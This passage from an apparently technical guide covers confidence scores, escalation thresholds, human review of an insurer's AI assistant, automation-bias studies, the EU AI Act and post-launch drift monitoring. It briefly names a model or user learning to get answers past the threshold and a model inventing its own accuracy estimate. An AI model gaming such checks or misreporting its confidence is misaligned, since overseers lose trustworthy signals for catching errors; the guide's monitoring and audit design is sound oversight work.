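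This success depends on the hint. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans, because the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The training had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to know when it was likely to be wrong. The 84% also overstates how well the model decides, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any guess in that range leads to escalation, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, where the guess matters, only 48% to 68% of choices were right.

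### A rule outside the model, or the model's own judgement

The insurer already has a calibrated score for each answer and knows its costs, so a line of ordinary code can apply the cost rule by comparing the score with 0.875. The code needs no training and makes no arithmetic mistakes. The insurer can read the threshold, change it when the price of a review changes, and keep it when it replaces the model, provided it recalibrates the score. If the insurer relied on the model's own judgement instead, escalations could fall sharply when it moved from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, even with the same instructions.

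The argument for relying on the model's judgement is that a rule can act only on what its designers measured. Most of Claude Code's reasons for stopping were practical, such as a missing password or a choice that belongs to the user, which a probability of being correct doesn't capture. The assistant may also detect that a customer's letter contradicts the claim form, which no score on its answer was built to do. A request from the model can also specify what it needs, while a low score only marks the answer as doubtful.

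The insurer can use both if the model's judgement can add reviews but not cancel them. The software sends every answer below the threshold and every irreversible step to a handler. The assistant may escalate other cases too, with a question that the handler can answer. An unnecessary question costs at most 5 euros for the review, so the insurer can tolerate seven of them for each question that prevents a 40-euro error.

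## How reviewers and readers use the score

If claims handlers catch 70% rather than all of the errors in the answers they review, the insurer's daily cost rises by 984 euros. Separate priors save 558.50 euros, so how well people review escalated answers can matter more than a better score.

### Judging an answer by its tone and length

People are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones just by reading them. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct. With ordinary explanations, their estimates had a ROC-AUC of about 0.6. Scores based on the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information that the probabilities contained.

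Steyvers and colleagues showed some participants explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. Opening with "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in the model's answers, and longer explanations raised it. The longer explanations did not help participants find errors. The ROC-AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and a level of certainty. The researchers also selected responses to simulate matching the wording to the model's actual confidence. This improved participants' calibration and discrimination but did not make their own answers more accurate. Participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

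Later results on length are mixed. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 model answers to reasoning problems, seven of them with planted errors. The estimated chance of spotting an error was 54% in medium-length answers, 31% in long ones and 25% in short ones. But with only seven wrong answers across three length groups, the particular questions may explain the difference. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither length nor readability predicted how much a conversational assistant persuaded people.

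### Numbers, words and colours

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 people who did not have medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty display. The other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded in red, with darker shades for lower token probabilities.

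| Display | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was wrong | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 57% | 65% |

Of these differences from the group without a display, only the rise in overall agreement with shaded words was statistically significant. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of an answer look safe. People who saw the diagram searched the web less often, on 25% of questions instead of 34%. The single score was the model's own stated confidence without recalibration, so a better score might have helped more.

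Hedging words can make people rely less on an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment with 404 people, first-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with a system's answers to medical questions. But people attach very different probabilities to the same words, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes, citing decades of research. One person may take "likely" to mean 0.65 and another 0.90.

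Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success showing a number and a colour together. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the display helped. But the ratings were averages from three models of different families, so they were based on evidence that ChatGPT's stated confidence would have lacked.

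Even a calibrated score may not help readers make better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which displayed scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

### When the displayed score is wrong

A miscalibrated score can make people's own confidence less accurate than if they had seen no score. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer yes/no reasoning questions and state their confidence, then revise both after seeing a model's answer. At first, people overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's own overconfident score. Accuracy rose by 5.6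 to 7 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. The added overconfidence could still do harm where people use their confidence to decide how much to check.

An older experiment, on photo recognition rather than language models, did find that people made worse decisions when an AI's displayed confidence didn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and varied only the confidence it displayed. When displayed confidence averaged 70%, people followed 28% of the wrong advice and their accuracy rose by 12 points. When it averaged 80%, they followed 41% of the wrong advice and gained only 7 points. When it averaged 60%, they also gained only about 7 points, because they rejected good advice. The experiment had no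 group without a score, so it can't show whether hiding the score would have been better.

Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores noticed that they were inflated. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each practice task. Most then recognised the problem, but they also began to reject good advice. Their results did not improve significantly, so warning users about miscalibrated scores is a poor substitute for recalibrating them.

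### Seeing the model's answer first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. Those given recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free recommendations.

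The drop was much larger in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions from a simulated AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Reviewers could instead judge the case before they see the model's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial measured the quality of the diagnoses but not how many AI errors the clinicians caught.

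People who judge a question before seeing the model's answer can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then look at a model's answer with its citations and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

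In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so this doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. But the insurer faces a similar and serious risk from a letter that accurately cites last year's policy.

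In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who judged cases before seeing the advice switched from a right assessment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases (7%). A trial of a specialised model in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a loss of accuracy in only 0.6% of observations. These rates depend on how often the advice is wrong, so neither can be used to estimate how many errors the insurer's handlers would miss.

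### What escalation does to the queue

A good score sends many hard cases to review. With separate priors, 82 of the insurer's 178 escalated answers are wrong, or 46%, compared with 10% of all answers, and the escalated answers include all 100 unusual questions. Suppose a routine answer takes 6 minutes to check and an unusual one takes 15. The average is then 6.9 minutes for all answers but 11 for escalated ones. If the insurer based its estimate of 5 euros per review on a random sample, an escalated answer would cost about 8 euros to review. The insurer should measure the cost on escalated answers before setting the threshold.

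A weak score causes the opposite problem. At the bank in Huang and colleagues' study, the published rates for a threshold of 0.5 imply that about 78% of the withheld answers were right. A reviewer who sees mostly right answers has reason to expect the next one to be right and to read it less carefully. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. That review covered older systems in aviation, medicine and the military, but handlers with a long queue also have to divide their attention.

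A "low confidence" flag alone doesn't help the handler decide where to look, because two answers that both score 0.66 may need different checks. If the samples disagree on a routine question, the handler should check the conflicting amounts against the contract. If they agree on an unusual question, any error is probably a misreading they all share, so the handler has to read the policy wording independently.

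### Designing the review step

The flag should therefore give its reason, such as "three of ten drafts give a different limit", which is different from showing the model's argument for its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm. The insurer could show the conflicting drafts and the relevant policy passage, with its date, and leave out the model's justification. This evidence is indirect because the studies tested explanations of answers, not of flags.

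The evidence for having handlers judge a claim before they see the model's answer is weak, so the insurer could reserve a full independent judgement for large claims. For other claims, the handler could look up the limit in the contract before opening the draft letter. The model shouldn't receive the handler's view before it answers, because Everett and colleagues found signs that clinicians' first answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

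The insurer also needs to measure its own catch rate, which it can do by adding answers with known errors to the queue and removing them before anything goes out. Adding five a day would give 50 in ten working days and cost 250 euros in reviews. If handlers catch 35 of the 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of 57% to 83%, which puts the threshold between 0.78 and 0.85. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated limit, because an absurd amount is too easy to spot. The test should also include answers known to be right, to show how often handlers change them by mistake.

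Limiting reviewers' load may cost very little. In the example with large and small claims from the section on thresholds, assume that handlers catch 70% of errors. The total cost is then about 2,600 euros a day if they review all 178 escalated answers, and about 2,580 if they review only the 100 with the highest expected loss. If the lighter load raised the catch rate to 90%, the total would fall to about 2,030 euros, but that improvement is uncertain. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists switch to wrong answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

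### Whether confidence is enough for trust

Murthy and Sanneman (2025), in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, argue that confidence metrics and trust scores cover only one dimension of trust. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (2025) makes the related argument that research on uncertainty should centre on the people who use it. Even if 98% of the insurer's assistant's answers are right, a customer may reasonably distrust it because the company shares personal data or ignores complaints, and a probability of correctness doesn't address either concern.

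The argument for a narrow score is that a decision rule needs a quantity someone can test. The insurer can test a probability of correctness on labelled answers and compare it with a threshold, but it could do neither with a number that also included privacy and fairness. This argument is convincing for the software that routes answers, because the cost rule uses only the probability of an error. It is much weaker for a score on a handler's screen, because the experiments with displayed scores show that people can misuse them. The insurer should therefore test whether a display raises the catch rate before adopting it.

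### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override an output. Neither article requires a confidence score on each answer.

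These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an assistant that only answers questions about household policies probably falls outside it.

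## Keeping the score valid after launch

The insurer fitted its score to one mix of questions, one model and one set of policy documents, and all of these will change, sometimes without anyone at the company choosing it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a provider's new model version, an edited prompt or updated documents can alter a system's behaviour without a visible change to the company's own code.

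| What changes | First sign |
|---|---|
| New kinds of question | More questions that fit no existing class |
| The base rate | More errors at every score, and less agreement among samples |
| The model, prompt or settings | A sudden jump in the spread of scores |
| The documents | More errors on one topic, while its scores stay high |
| A model or user that learns to pass the threshold | More answers pass, but they are less often right |

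New kinds of question have the simplest remedy, which is to withhold the answer. The sample code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for any answer whose class has no fitted threshold.

Users can learn to get an answer past the threshold by asking again. Samples agree for 40% of the insurer's wrong answers. If a broker tries up to three wordings of a question and the attempts are independent, a wrong answer passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The insurer should link repeated questions and treat them as one case.

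### Correcting for a changed base rate

Suppose the insurer rewrites its household policy, and accuracy on routine questions falls from 95% to 80%. If the samples still agree for 94% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, only the prior has changed. The insurer can then correct every score in that class by rescaling its odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds fall from 19 to 4. A routine answer with agreeing samples had odds of 44.65, so its new odds are 44.65 × 4/19 = 9.4, and its score falls from 0.978 to 0.904. That is still above the general threshold of 0.875 but below the large-claim threshold of 0.958, so handlers now have to review such answers when they concern large claims.

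Overall accuracy can be a poor indicator of this kind of change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, gives a worked example in which a changed base rate lowers accuracy only modestly but raises the ECE from 0.01 to 0.15. The guide also cites research in which 50 new labels restored most of the lost calibration. For the insurer, 50 labels would be too few, because an observed accuracy of 80% could then mean a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 91%. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96, on either side of the threshold.

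The correction fails if the signal now behaves differently. Suppose accuracy fell because the assistant still reads the old policy, so the samples agree on all 135 additional wrong answers a day. Of the 830 routine answers with agreeing samples, 153 are now wrong, so their score should be 0.816, not the rescaled 0.904. An insurer that trusted the rescaled score would send out all 830, and the errors would cost 6,120 euros a day, while reviewing all 830 would cost 4,150 euros.

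The insurer can tell these two cases apart by how often the samples agree. Before the change, they agreed on 91% of routine questions. A changed base rate alone would lower agreement to 83%, but with the outdated policy the rate is 92%. If accuracy falls but agreement doesn't, the insurer has to measure the likelihood ratios again.

Some signals stay more reliable than others after a change. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an agreement-based score had an ECE of 0.08 when moved to a different group of languages, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch's probe accepted far fewer answers at the same accuracy on unseen datasets, and the self-predictions that Yax and colleagues trained became less reliable outside their training data. An old recalibration can even be worse than none, as *Beyond Overconfidence*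 (2025) found for image classifiers on severely altered images.

### Model updates

A new model version can be better at finding errors and still make the old threshold useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen and Gemma versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better. But Qwen's scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation, while Gemma's fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal.

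Recalibration can fix a uniform shift like most of Qwen's, but not Gemma's changed order or Mistral's identical scores. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls to find out which problem a new version has. For the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, their test recommended recalibration, which reduced the share of proposals that one version passed and the other didn't from 33% to 19%. The insurer would also need labels, because disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right.

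The shift can be very large. Under one prompt in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of a small set of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the prompt or the surrounding software moved either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five updates of models that mark essays, and all five changed how severely the models marked, with no consistent direction. You also can't simply reuse the old threshold with the new model. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), the threshold that produced 2% false alarms differed more than threefold across six models.

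Changing a model's settings can invalidate a guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions fixed and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. They used a conformal method that returns a set of possible answers, which should include the right one 90% of the time. On one difficult benchmark, with eight small models, the rate was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% when they didn't. The size of the effect varied widely, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. An IT department that compresses a model to save memory should therefore treat the compressed version as a new model.

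Providers may also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Using a dated version name is safer, but may not completely avoid the problem. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's behaviour as an evaluator changed between May and June 2026 under an unchanged dated name. The idea that the model was silently updated is an inference from this one case.

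Before switching versions, the insurer can run both on the same questions and count how often the outcome changes, for example from sending an answer to escalating it. *RADE* (2026) proposes this measure and warns that it misses answers whose content changes while the outcome stays the same. Some changes are just noise. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. The insurer can't label only the answers most likely to have got worse, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably identifies them.

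A small comparison that finds no harm is weak evidence that a new version is safe. In an example equivalent to one in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), the new version is 20 points worse than the old one, the operator tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. The operator would release this version 56% of the time if they blocked updates only when the test proved a loss of more than 5 points, but less than 0.1% of the time if they required proof that the loss was within 5 points.

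### Errors that nobody labels

After launch, most of the insurer's new labels come from handlers, who review only the answers below the threshold. With separate priors, they review 178 answers a day and find 82 errors. The 18 errors among the 822 accepted answers are labelled only if a customer complains. If the outdated policy produced another 135 errors on which the samples agreed, the reviewed answers would show no change.

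Recalibrating on the reviewed answers makes the score worse. Handlers review about 78 routine answers a day, all of which have disagreeing samples, and 65.5% of these answers are right. If an insurer used 65.5% as the new prior for routine questions, the score for routine answers with agreeing samples would drop from 0.978 to 0.817. Every answer would then fall below the threshold, and reviews would cost 5,000 euros a day instead of about 890.

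The remedy is to audit some accepted answers at random and weight each label by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the insurer audits 2% of accepted answers, each audited answer counts as 50, while each answer below the threshold counts as 1. Over 20 days, handlers would review 1,566 routine answers, of which 1,026 are right, and audit about 329, of which about 322 are right. The weighted accuracy is

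(1,026 + 322 × 50) / (1,566 + 329 × 50) = 17,126 / 18,016 = 0.951

which is close to the true 95%. The insurer can use the same weights to refit Platt scaling or the likelihood ratios.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use such weights to adjust the threshold continuously. The operator chooses α, the share of all errors that may go unreviewed, a random audit rate γ and a step size η. Each error that a reviewer finds then moves the threshold:

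- An error below the threshold lowers it by η × α.
- An error in a random audit raises it by η × (1 − γ − α)/γ.

The insurer currently misses 18 of 100 errors a day, so α = 0.18 would keep that miss rate. With γ = 0.02, an error found in an audit raises the threshold by 40η, and an error found in review lowers it by 0.18η. Audits find about 0.36 errors a day and reviews find 82, so the daily increases and decreases roughly cancel.

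The method controls the share of missed errors without assuming anything about the questions or the quality of the score, even if a model or user adapts to earlier decisions. But it assumes that reviewers are always right, and it can be slow. The share of missed errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors so far. With η = 0.001, that bound takes 10,500 errors, or 105 days at the insurer's rate, to fall to 10 percentage points. The insurer can instead keep its cost-based threshold and use the audits only to recalibrate the score.

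### How many answers to audit

With 800 accepted answers a day, a 2% audit checks 16 and costs 80 euros. By the binomial rule, auditors need to check 299 answers without finding an error to be 95% confident that under 1% of accepted answers are wrong. At this rate, that takes about 19 days.

The insurer would almost certainly fail that test, because about 2.2% of its accepted answers are wrong. It should expect six or seven errors in 299 answers, and with seven it could claim only that the error rate is under about 4.4%. That is still far below 12.5%, the rate at which reviewing accepted answers would cost no more than sending them out unreviewed. If auditors catch only 70% of errors, they will see 1.5% instead of 2.2%, so the insurer should divide the observed rate by the fraction of errors the auditors catch.

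A higher audit rate makes sense just after launch, because a threshold may let through more errors on new cases than intended. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a threshold chosen on 200 cases to keep the error rate at 10% led to a 14% error rate on new cases.

Audits are also slow to find a narrow fault. If an outdated document makes 40 accepted answers a day wrong, a 2% audit has a 55% chance of catching at least one on the first day and 91% within three days. Over those three days, the errors cost 4,800 euros. Testing the assistant on affected questions whenever a document changes is much cheaper.

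### Unequal effects on groups

Calibration is often worse outside English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured an average ECE of 0.23 for Llama 3 on non-English questions and 0.05 on English ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer one reason in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. Training models to follow instructions in widely used languages made them more confident in languages with little training data, but hardly more accurate. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in Mandarin and 11% in English.

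A shared threshold can make such differences worse. Suppose 50 routine questions a day arrive in a language that the assistant handles less well, with 80% of answers right instead of 95%, and the samples agree for 80% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. Before the threshold is applied, 20% of these customers' answers are wrong, four times the 5% rate for other customers. Among accepted answers, 17.5% of theirs are wrong, about eight times the 2.2% rate for the others. The threshold makes accepted answers more accurate for both groups but doubles the ratio between their error rates. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that this can happen when classifiers withhold uncertain predictions.

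Which group will lose is not always obvious. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, ranked a small model's answers in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu by confidence and passed the least confident half to a larger model. The share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 points, and English had the lowest average, at 44%. In the most unequal case, the shared ranking was 0.69 points more accurate overall than giving each language the same quota. On average, equal quotas raised accuracy in English by 1.35 points and lowered it in the other languages by 0.26 to 0.56. They did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages. The tests used small open models and multiple-choice questions.

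The insurer would do better to use a separate prior and likelihood ratio for the language, which would send these answers to handlers. A 2% audit would cover only about one of them a day, so the insurer could audit 20% and give each audited answer a weight of 5. Review also makes these customers wait longer for a reply, so *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* recommends monitoring how often each group gets an automatic answer, as well as how often the answer is wrong.

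### A monitoring plan

For every answer, the insurer should log the kind of question, the language, the raw signals, the score, the threshold and the decision. It should also log the answer's chance of being reviewed, which is needed to calculate the weights. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the threshold and grader version with each reviewed case, so that reviewers can trace a change in the error rate to its cause. The insurer should also record the versions of the model, prompt, documents and recalibration. It should leave missing scores blank. In one tool described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, old files loaded with a confidence of 1.0, so every imported label looked certain.

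Each week, the insurer can plot these figures for every kind of question and language:

- the weighted accuracy in each score band, next to the average score
- the error rate among audited answers, with its uncertainty range
- the share of answers accepted, and the share with agreeing samples
- the waiting time for escalated answers, and the reviewers' catch rate

It also needs a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version, precision or decoding settings change, and pausing or returning to the old version if reliability drops noticeably. The insurer should also rerun the set whenever prompts or documents change, and weekly to catch unannounced updates.

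The remaining triggers depend on the insurer's costs and audit size. A 2% audit covers about 112 accepted answers a week.

| What the insurer sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| 7 or more errors in the weekly audit | Labels more answers, finds the cause and recalibrates |
| An unexplained jump in the share accepted or the share with agreeing samples | Labels 100 fresh answers of the affected kind |
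| 14 or more errors in the weekly audit | Suspends automatic use |
| An unannounced model change, missing signals, or most answers on one score | Suspends automatic use until the test set passes |

At the current error rate of 2.2%, chance alone would produce seven or more errors in a week less than once a year. Fourteen errors in 112 is the break-even rate of 12.5%. The weekly count is much less sensitive to small changes. If the error rate doubled to 4.4%, only about one week in five would reach seven errors, so the insurer should also check the total over several weeks.

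Suspending automatic use for every question would send handlers 1,000 answers a day. At an average of 6.9 minutes each, that is 115 hours of work a day, which few claims departments could take on at short notice. The software should therefore let the insurer suspend automatic use for a single kind of question or a single language, or switch back to the previous model with the recalibration and threshold made for that model.
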